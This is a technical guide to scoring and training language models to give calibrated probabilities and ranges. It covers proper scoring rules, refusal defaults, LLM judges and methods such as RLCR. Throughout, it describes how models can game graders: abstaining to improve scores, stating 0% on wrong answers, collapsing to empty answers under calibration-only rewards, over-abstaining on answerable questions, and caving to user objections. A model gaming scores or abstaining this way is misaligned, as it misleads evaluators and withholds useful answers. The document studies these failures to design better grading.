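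When the probability is the model's confidence in its own answer, the Brier score has a loophole. A model gets a perfect score for answering "The capital of Australia is Paris, and I'm 0% sure", because the answer is wrong and the stated confidence is zero. The threshold scheme can close this loophole. As Moon notes, proper scores are mixtures of threshold rules. Suppose the grader applies every threshold *t* from 0 to 1 to the model's stated confidence *p*, awards *t* points for abstaining, and averages the results. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − *p*)²/2 and a wrong one earns ½ − *p*²/2.

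This rule subtracts half the Brier score from 1 for a right answer and from ½ for a wrong one. The wrong answer "Paris, 0%" now earns 0.5, and the right answer "Canberra, 90%" earns 0.995. The model does best by choosing the answer it thinks is most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

### What a refusal should score

A proper score loses much of its value if the assistant can choose which questions are scored. Suppose an assistant correctly estimates that one sale has a 90% chance of completing and another has a 60% chance. If it gives both estimates, its expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, an average of 0.165. If it declines to forecast the second sale and the grader ignores refusals, its average improves to 0.09. It then appears to be a much better forecaster, although its forecasting ability hasn't changed and one seller has received no estimate.

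The solution is to give each refusal the score that a default forecast would have earned. With a default of 50%, the second sale scores 0.25 and the average becomes 0.17, slightly worse than answering both. With the base rate of 76% as the default, the average is 0.178. Refusing now has the same effect as stating the default, so under a proper score a model can't improve its expected score by refusing when its own estimate differs from the default.

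The default probability assigned to a refusal still matters. If it is the base rate, the model gets credit for a number it may not have known, so a badly informed model can improve its score by refusing. A default of 50% penalizes refusals heavily on rare events. If 2% of such events happen, a refusal scores 0.25, while an answer of "2%" scores about 0.02 on average. That penalty seems right for an assistant, since a user who receives a refusal doesn't learn the base rate.

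Scoring skipped questions with a default forecast can reward refusal if the default is too good. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, fills missing forecasts on prediction-market questions with the crowd's forecast. This had no effect on the top models, because they answered every question, but a weak model could raise its score by skipping the questions on which the crowd knew more.

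Graders should apply the same default to vague words and disclaimers, and record technical failures separately because, unlike refusals, they aren't evidence of reluctance. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) collected 1,007 forecasts from 12 models. Another 109 were missing, some because of software faults and others because models had declined certain questions.

Giving credit for "I don't know" can reward models for abstaining on questions they could answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions sharply increased abstention in every model tested. Without the option, the models correctly answered most of the questions they had abstained on. Models chose the extra option even when it was a random word instead of "Unknown". A grader should therefore ask some of the questions both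 with and without the option before treating an abstention as real ignorance.

### Scoring a range

The coverage of a model's ranges is easy to game. A model asked for 80% intervals could give an absurdly wide range four times out of five and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time. Its coverage would be almost perfect, but none of its ranges would be useful.

Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which charges for width as well as for misses:

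$$\text{interval score} = \text{width} + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance by which the range missed}$$

Here α is the probability that the range is supposed to leave out, so for an 80% interval α is 0.2 and each unit of miss costs 10. Lower scores are better. If the true value is 65, four possible ranges score as follows:

| 80% interval | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
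| 40 to 60 | 20 | 5 | 70 |
| 49 to 51 | 2 | 14 | 142 |
| 0 to 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The range from 40 to 60 missed the true value but scores far better than the range from 0 to 200, which was certain to contain it but gave very little information. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasts, calls the two faults that the score penalizes "cowardice" and "recklessness".

The multiplier of 10 rewards honest 80% intervals. Raising the top of the range by one unit always adds 1 point to the penalty, but removes 10 points if the true value lies further up. That is worthwhile as long as the chance of a value above the range is more than 10%. The same holds at the bottom, so the best range leaves out 10% at each end, as an honest 80% interval should. If each unit of miss added only 4 points, the best range would leave out 25% at each end, and the model would learn to give 50% intervals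 and label them 80%.

The score is in the same units as the answer, so a miss of 500 house sales would far outweigh a miss of two weeks when scores are averaged. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) divides the score by a constant to set the units. The grader has to choose that constant before seeing the model's range. For quantities that could be wrong by a factor of two or more, such as the number of house sales in a town, it's better to take logarithms of the range's endpoints and the true value before scoring.

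Some methods produce infinitely wide ranges. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) leaves these out of the average and reports their share separately. That is sensible for comparing statistical methods, but an assistant could exploit it by giving an infinite range whenever a question was hard. A grader should replace each infinite range with a default, such as the range that covers the middle 80% of past cases.

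### Questions without an outcome yet

None of these scores can be calculated until the grader knows what happened. Until then, the grader can measure how far the model's forecast is from a good crowd's. *ForecastBench* scores forecasts on open prediction-market questions by their squared difference from the previous day's crowd forecast, then replaces that with the real score once the question resolves.

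If the model forecasts *p* and the event's true probability equals the crowd's forecast *c*, the model's expected Brier score is (*p* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*). The model could have avoided only the first term, the squared difference. But if that difference is used as the score, a model that copies the crowd gets a perfect zero, and a model that uses information the crowd has missed gets a worse score for it.

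There is no market on the seller's flat. A grader could give the same facts to several conveyancers and estate agents, have each write down a probability independently, and use the median in the same way. This would be too expensive for thousands of questions, so most replies would need a rubric, a marking guide that awards points for features of the answer. One for the seller's question might be:

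- 3 points for a usable figure that answers the question
- 3 points for a base rate or other basis that the grader can check
- 2 points for adjusting the figure sensibly to the details of the case
- 1 point for saying what would change the estimate
- 1 point for using no more precision than the evidence supports

"About 15%", with the earlier explanation about sales that haven't fallen through in the first four weeks, would earn all 10 points. A bare "12%" would earn 3 or 4, and "it's possible, but most sales go ahead" would earn at most 1 or 2 for its rough basis. The grader has to check that the basis is real, or the model will learn to add "according to national statistics" to an invented number.

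A rubric can give full marks to several different numbers, so it isn't a proper scoring rule, and its marks should be provisional. The grader can store each forecast with its date and a precise rule for deciding the outcome, then calculate the Brier score once the outcome is known. If replies that earned points for stating their basis are no more accurate than the rest, the rubric is rewarding a style of writing.

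Scoring questions as soon as they resolve introduces a bias. Some sales collapse within four weeks, when hardly any have completed. A grader who scored only the resolved questions after four weeks would see almost only failures, and the most pessimistic assistant would score best. It's safer to wait until nearly all the sales in a group have completed or collapsed, or to ask only about a fixed date, such as whether the sale will collapse within four weeks.

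### Whether language models can do the marking

Developers often use a language model as the judge because human grading is slow and expensive. Older judges marked replies down for expressing doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five judges a question, a reference answer and a reply to mark, then added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the replies without changing the facts. The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4 replies that people had marked correct.

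| Judge | Plain wording | Doubtful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Human judges were 87.3% accurate on plain replies and 87.0% on replies that expressed doubt, so the wording hardly affected their accuracy. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the bias was strong enough to reverse a ranking. GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% once the researchers added phrases expressing doubt to GPT-4o's.

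Some of the phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", were strong enough that a judge might reasonably treat the reply as an abstention. The study also didn't test numerical probabilities, so it doesn't show how a judge would treat "about 25%".

On a newer benchmark, the effects were smaller in stronger judges. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of replies that people had ranked, then rewrote the worse reply to sound more certain and the better one to sound less certain. Among the pairs each judge had originally got right, this reversed 5.9% of verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3% from o4-mini, 35.3% from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68.4% from Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically to judge. For reward models, the reversal rate ranged from about 6% to 28%.

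They also tested concreteness by adding specific details, such as figures and technical terms, to the worse reply and removing them from the better one. This reversed only 1.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts but 45.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 75.1% of those from Auto-J 13B, another specialised judge. A weak judge could therefore reward numbers rather than punish them, preferring an invented "12.4%" to an honest "about a quarter".

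Even the small percentages for the best judges probably overstate the bias. Across all the benchmark's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 right verdicts to wrong and 291 wrong ones to right, so many of the changes may have been noise. The judges in both studies are old by late 2026, and the newer judges in the image study by Liang and colleagues preferred cautious wording. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the judge, the task and the instructions, so a developer has to measure it for its own judge, for example by submitting the same estimate in plain, doubtful and emphatic wording and comparing the marks.

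A judge that is too lenient causes a different problem. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compared training models with a judge to training them with an answer key. One model abstained half as often and gave twice as many wrong answers when trained with a lenient judge instead of the key, even though "I don't know" earned high credit.

The safest way to grade a reply is to have a language model extract the probability or range, or record that there isn't one, and then use a formula to calculate the Brier or interval score. Language models are good at this kind of sorting. In Moon's study, a language model judge agreed with human-checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample of replies, compared with 83.8% for a program that looked for matching answers and stock phrases. The choice matters, since two of Moon's hypothesis tests gave a different result when the program did the marking.

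### How a good score can mislead

A proper score rewards honesty on average, but in a single case it can favor the worse forecast. Suppose a sale has a 25% chance of collapsing, and one assistant says 25% while another says 60%. If the sale collapses, the second assistant gets the better score, 0.16 against 0.56. The seller might well conclude that the first assistant was useless.

This luck takes many questions to even out. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a skilled forecaster can improve on the prices in a busy prediction market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. If two assistants forecast events that each have a 70% chance, and one always says 70% while the other always says 60%, their expected scores differ by 0.01. After ten questions, the worse assistant is ahead 35% of the time. The better one needs about 230 independent questions to have a 95% chance of being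 ahead, and about 660 to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

A forecasting test can have fewer independent questions than its total suggests. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, turned 322 market questions into 1,610 by asking each one at five dates. The five forecasts for each question share one outcome, so the test provides much less evidence than 1,610 separate questions would.

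A forecaster's score can depend more on the choice of questions than on skill. If 5% of the events in a test happen, someone who always says 5% scores 0.0475. If half of them happen, always giving the base rate scores 0.25. A score of 0.06 is therefore worse than the base rate's score on the first test, while 0.20 is better than the base rate's score on the second. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tested models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares each model with the base rate. When it compares two models, it uses only the questions that both answered, which is fair to both but hides refusals.

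A skill score compares the model with the base rate in one number, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the base rate's. A perfect model has a skill of 1, and one that only matches the base rate has a skill of 0. In the earlier audit, the model scored 0.18 and the base rate 0.24, so the model's skill was 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the advantage of misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. Graders can therefore report skill on a large test while awarding points by the Brier score itself.

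An unbalanced question set can also make a biased model look accurate. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, the median forecast was 60%, but only 14 of the 31 events happened. If most of the events had happened, the same lean towards "yes" would have looked like skill. A developer should finalize the questions before testing any model and include similar numbers of likely and unlikely events.

Users may also dislike the answers that score best. Someone hoping to move house may prefer "it should be fine" to "there's a one in four chance that the sale collapses", and people tend to prefer narrow ranges to ones wide enough to be right. If a developer adds user ratings to the accuracy score, a model can make up for a worse forecast by being more reassuring. The developer can avoid this by first choosing the forecast by its Brier score, then showing users several replies that all contain that forecast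 and asking which explains it best. Users' preferences would then affect the tone and length of the answer but not the forecast.

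## Training models to state calibrated numbers

A developer can use a proper scoring rule to train a model as well as to grade it. This greatly reduces overconfidence on questions like those in the training data, but usually helps less on other topics. Most published methods teach a model to give a confidence score when prompted, so they may do little to make an assistant give numbers unprompted in conversation. A sensible first choice is the method that needs the least data.

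### Teaching a model to admit its own doubts

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning needs only a list of questions, without the answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe the steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the model (they took ten).
2. For each answer, measure how many of the others are consistent with it.
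3. Add a hedge to match, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%.
4. Train the model on the hedged answers.

A score of 1 means the wording matched the model's consistency perfectly, and 0.5 means the two were unrelated. Training raised the score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on trivia, while prompting it to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across three sets of questions. A numerical version scored 0.81, but its number came from an extra component attached to the model and didn't appear in the reply.

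The method trains a model to report how consistently it gives an answer, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to call it certain. The problem would probably be worst for forecasts, because a tuned model may predict the likelier outcome in every sample. The method would then label that outcome "certain" even if its chance were only 75%.

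The wording of a hedge can also mislead readers. The tuned model had so little confidence in its trivia answers that it described about 54% of them as "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it sometimes replied that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell did. A reader would think the model had ruled Michell out. "My best guess is Roger Michell, but I'm only about 15% sure" would be clearer.

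### Repairing the reward model

Developers who already do preference training can reuse that data to train calibration. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, first tested how stated confidence affects reward models' scores. They gave one copy of an answer a random confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and an identical copy a random confidence of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. Zhou and colleagues found a similar penalty for the phrase "I think".

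Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs, named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence statement, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1 and an answer scores 1.5, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 1.9 and stating 10% lowers it to 1.1. If the answer scores 0.5 instead, stating 90% lowers the reward to 0.1 and stating 10% raises it to 0.9.

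This isn't a proper scoring rule. As with the plain error, a model that expects an above-average score does best by claiming 100%, however unsure it is. The model also learns to be confident in answers that the reward model scores highly, which may be wrong.

PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced calibration error, but it stayed high on school maths problems. Calibration error, the usual measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by stated confidence, where 0 is perfect. When Llama 3 8B answered commonsense questions without reasoning first, the error was 0.17 with ordinary preference training, 0.12 with PPO-M and 0.05 with PPO-C, with almost the same accuracy. On the maths problems, the model got only about 11% right but remained almost certain of its answers, so the error was 0.88 with ordinary training, 0.84 with PPO-M and 0.80 with PPO-C.

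Leng and colleagues also tried asking for confidence during training without repairing the reward model. This raised the calibration error on the commonsense questions from 0.17 to 0.22, so a developer who only adds "state your confidence" to the training prompts may worsen overconfidence. Newer methods that compare confidence with correct answers have largely replaced the two repairs, but the check with identical answers is still worth running because it needs no training.

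### Rewarding what a reader can work out

In 2024, Band and colleagues took a different approach, which they call linguistic calibration. They rewarded a model for writing text that helps a reader make good forecasts. They trained it on trivia questions with known answers, each turned into a request for a paragraph on the subject.

In the first stage, the model writes many paragraphs on the same subject, and a second model merges them into one that states how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band as the answer and 5% name another, the merged paragraph gives confidence levels that match those percentages. The developer then trains the first model on the merged paragraphs.

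In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, a "reader" model sees a new paragraph and the original question, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the right answer. If the paragraph leads the reader to put 60% on the right answer, the reward is about −0.5, and if it leads the reader to put 5% there, the reward is about −3. Bluffing and vagueness both tend to lower the reward, because a bluff can lead the reader to a wrong answer and a vague paragraph doesn't help it pick out the right one.

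Llama 2 7B became much better calibrated than a version trained only for factual accuracy, and was about as accurate or more accurate. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, which weren't in the training data. Human readers also benefited.

This method comes closest to what an assistant needs because the numbers appear in ordinary prose. But the prose can be tiresome to read. In a sample biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, almost every sentence contains a phrase such as "75% confidence" or "I am uncertain". Band and colleagues also noticed that their models made more claims that were correct but imprecise. A grader who checks claims one at a time gives these full credit, so a developer who grades this way could reward vagueness.

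### Correctness minus the Brier loss

In 2025, a group at MIT found a simpler reward for questions with an answer key. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and its confidence *q*, and earns

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

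$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which earns *p*² on average. An honest model that is right 60% of the time therefore earns 0.36, and improving to 70% raises this to 0.49. It gains by being accurate as well as honest, and "Paris, 0%" earns nothing. (This is the same rule that closed that loophole earlier, doubled and with 1 subtracted.)

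The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, with one or both key paragraphs removed from two thirds of the questions. They tested the model on held-out questions from the same source and on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error, familiar questions | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
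|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports that RLCR cut calibration error "by up to 90 percent". That figure matches the results on familiar questions. On the other datasets, the RLCR model's error was a little less than half that of the model trained only for correctness, but its confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points, which is too much for its stated confidence to be reliable.

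The correctness term is essential: when Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Replacing the Brier loss with the logarithmic score is also risky. An honest answer then has a negative average reward unless it's at least 65% likely to be right, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores higher. In a toy guessing game, a model trained this way stopped guessing. The same reward caused no collapse on the paragraph questions, where accuracy was 59.5%.

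Part of the benefit came from having the model write out its doubts before stating its confidence. Without that step, the error on familiar questions was 0.09 instead of 0.03, but the replies were less than half as long.

RLCR doesn't work equally well on every model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the error on familiar questions fell only from 0.36 with the correctness reward to 0.23 with RLCR. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so better settings might have helped.

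*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause: in this kind of training, the model learns only from confidence values it already produces. If every sampled reply gives 90% or 95%, training can't reinforce 75%, even when 75% would earn a higher reward. A developer can first train the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence values. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports an error of 0.031 on familiar questions with supervised training alone. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

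### Training on what happened

Forecasts can be scored against what actually happened. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), small models produced their own competing forecasts for 9,800 resolved questions from Polymarket. The researchers ranked the forecasts by how close they came to the outcomes and used the rankings for preference training, so they didn't need human raters.

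*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the Brier score directly as the reward. A reply without a valid probability lost either 1 point, the same as a completely certain wrong answer, or 0.25 points, the same as answering 50%. Both penalties remove the incentive to evade, but the 1-point penalty scores a refusal below almost any number.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions drawn from the news. The model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability. On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 and its calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. Training with the logarithmic score gave almost the same Brier score and a lower calibration error, 0.043. The logarithmic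 score is safe here because each question specifies the event to predict, so the model can't choose an answer it knows is wrong.

Always stating the base rate of 28.5% would have scored 0.204 on those questions. The model's skill, its improvement over the base rate, therefore rose from about 0.09 to 0.19. Some of the gain probably came from learning that most such questions resolve "no", since the trained models gave low probabilities more often. That could make forecasts worse on topics where "yes" is more common. But the model also got better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, and lowering every forecast equally wouldn't have changed the ranking.

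A forecaster also has to find the evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive and forecast each of 1,028 events at several dates, scoring every forecast. On later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores look poor beside the others because many questions had several possible outcomes and the Brier score adds up the errors for all of them. Giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.771 and 0.680 on the two benchmarks.

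Ye and colleagues also explain that dividing rewards by their spread, the rescaling step that can distort penalties for wrong answers, can produce miscalibrated forecasts even when training uses a proper score. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and the sampled forecasts are all close to that. Their Brier scores vary about 2.3 times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so the division weakens the training signal more in the cases where it happens. Training then pushes the forecasts toward about 16%. In the researchers' tests, the division worsened the Brier score but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the damage. Leaving out the division avoids the problem.

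A model can also practise on questions written automatically from news stories. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made about 52,000 questions from 248,000 articles and trained Qwen3 8B to name an outcome and state its confidence. They found that rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, while using only the RLCR reward, which they call a Brier score, discouraged exploration on hard questions. This may be because the expected reward follows the *p*² curve, so improving a guess from 5% to 10% likely to be right adds only 0.0075, while improving one from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. To encourage exploration, they added another point for a right answer, which increases the reward for improving an unlikely guess without changing the best confidence to state.

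The trained model was competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. However, the researchers removed questions with numeric answers during a filtering step that cut the set from 150,500 questions to 62,279. They therefore trained the model to state its confidence in answers such as names and places, but not to estimate quantities such as the number of homes sold in a town. To improve those estimates, a developer would need to add questions about quantities and grade the model's ranges with the interval score.

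### How the training goes wrong

Confidence learned on quizzes may not carry over to forecasts. In a quiz, the model judges whether it remembers a fact. To answer the seller's question, it has to estimate how often sales like theirs fail, and a good memory for facts isn't enough for that. RLCR's error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 between one set of questions with known answers and others, so the increase could be larger on forecasts. The evidence for transfer in the opposite direction is better, since Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts also improved calibration on other benchmarks. This is a reason to include real forecasts in the training data from the start.

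The model may also learn to give numbers only when a format demands them. RLCR's prompt requires the model to state its confidence between special tags, and Leng and colleagues asked for confidence in only a quarter of their single-turn training prompts. A model trained this way could be well calibrated inside the tags and still tell the seller that "it's possible". The developer could adapt the reader from linguistic calibration, by asking forecasting questions in everyday language and having a second model extract the probability from the reply. A reply without a probability would be scored as 50%.

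Too much training on numbers can make a model give them where they don't belong. After training on maths with one version of RLCR, a model sometimes worked out the right answer to a non-maths question, then put a random number in the answer box. Its average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell to 43.8%, and a one-line warning in the prompt brought it back to 49.8%.

A model's stated confidence can also drift towards a few round values. This does little harm if the model uses ten or so of them sensibly. But a model that is always about 90% confident can look well calibrated by luck, as the correctness-only model in the RLCR study did on a commonsense dataset. A developer should check the spread of stated values and whether the model is right more often when it states higher confidence.

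Finally, none of these rewards scores a model's forecast after a user objects. If the assistant gives the seller a 25% chance of failure and the seller replies "Are you sure? That seems high", the model may drop to 10% just because the seller objected. The objection contains no new evidence, so if 25% was right, the change worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225. A model can learn to avoid this only if its training includes such exchanges and scores the second forecast. The training should also include replies with new evidence, such as a clean survey, or the model may learn never to revise its forecasts.

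### The acceptance test

A developer should release the trained model only if it does better than the old one on three measures taken together.

A test of calibration on unseen domains needs topics that were absent from training and, as Xu et al. recommend, events that were still unresolved during training. The developer should report calibration error for each topic, along with the skill score.

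The open-question part of the three-way audit tests whether the model gives useful numbers in ordinary conversation, using the product's real system prompt. A number counts as useful only if it answers the question and the model's estimates on that topic are more accurate than the base rate. The test should include occasional user objections and some questions that don't call for a number.

To check that confident errors have not risen, the developer should count wrong answers that the model states plainly or with at least 90% confidence, as a share of all factual questions asked. Counting them as a share of questions answered would make a model look worse for abstaining when it should. If each model gets a different set of 1,000 questions and the old model's rate is 5%, a change of less than about two percentage points could be due to chance. Giving both models the same questions makes smaller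 changes detectable.

Here is how three invented candidates might compare:

| Measure | Old model | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, trained topics | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Calibration error, unseen topics | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Open questions answered with a useful number | 30% | 31% | 68% | 85% |
| Confident errors | 5% | 4% | 5% | 9% |

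The developer should release Candidate B. Candidate A has the best result on the topics it trained on, but it has mostly learned to fill in a confidence box. Candidate C gives the most numbers without being asked, but it bluffs nearly twice as often as the old model.
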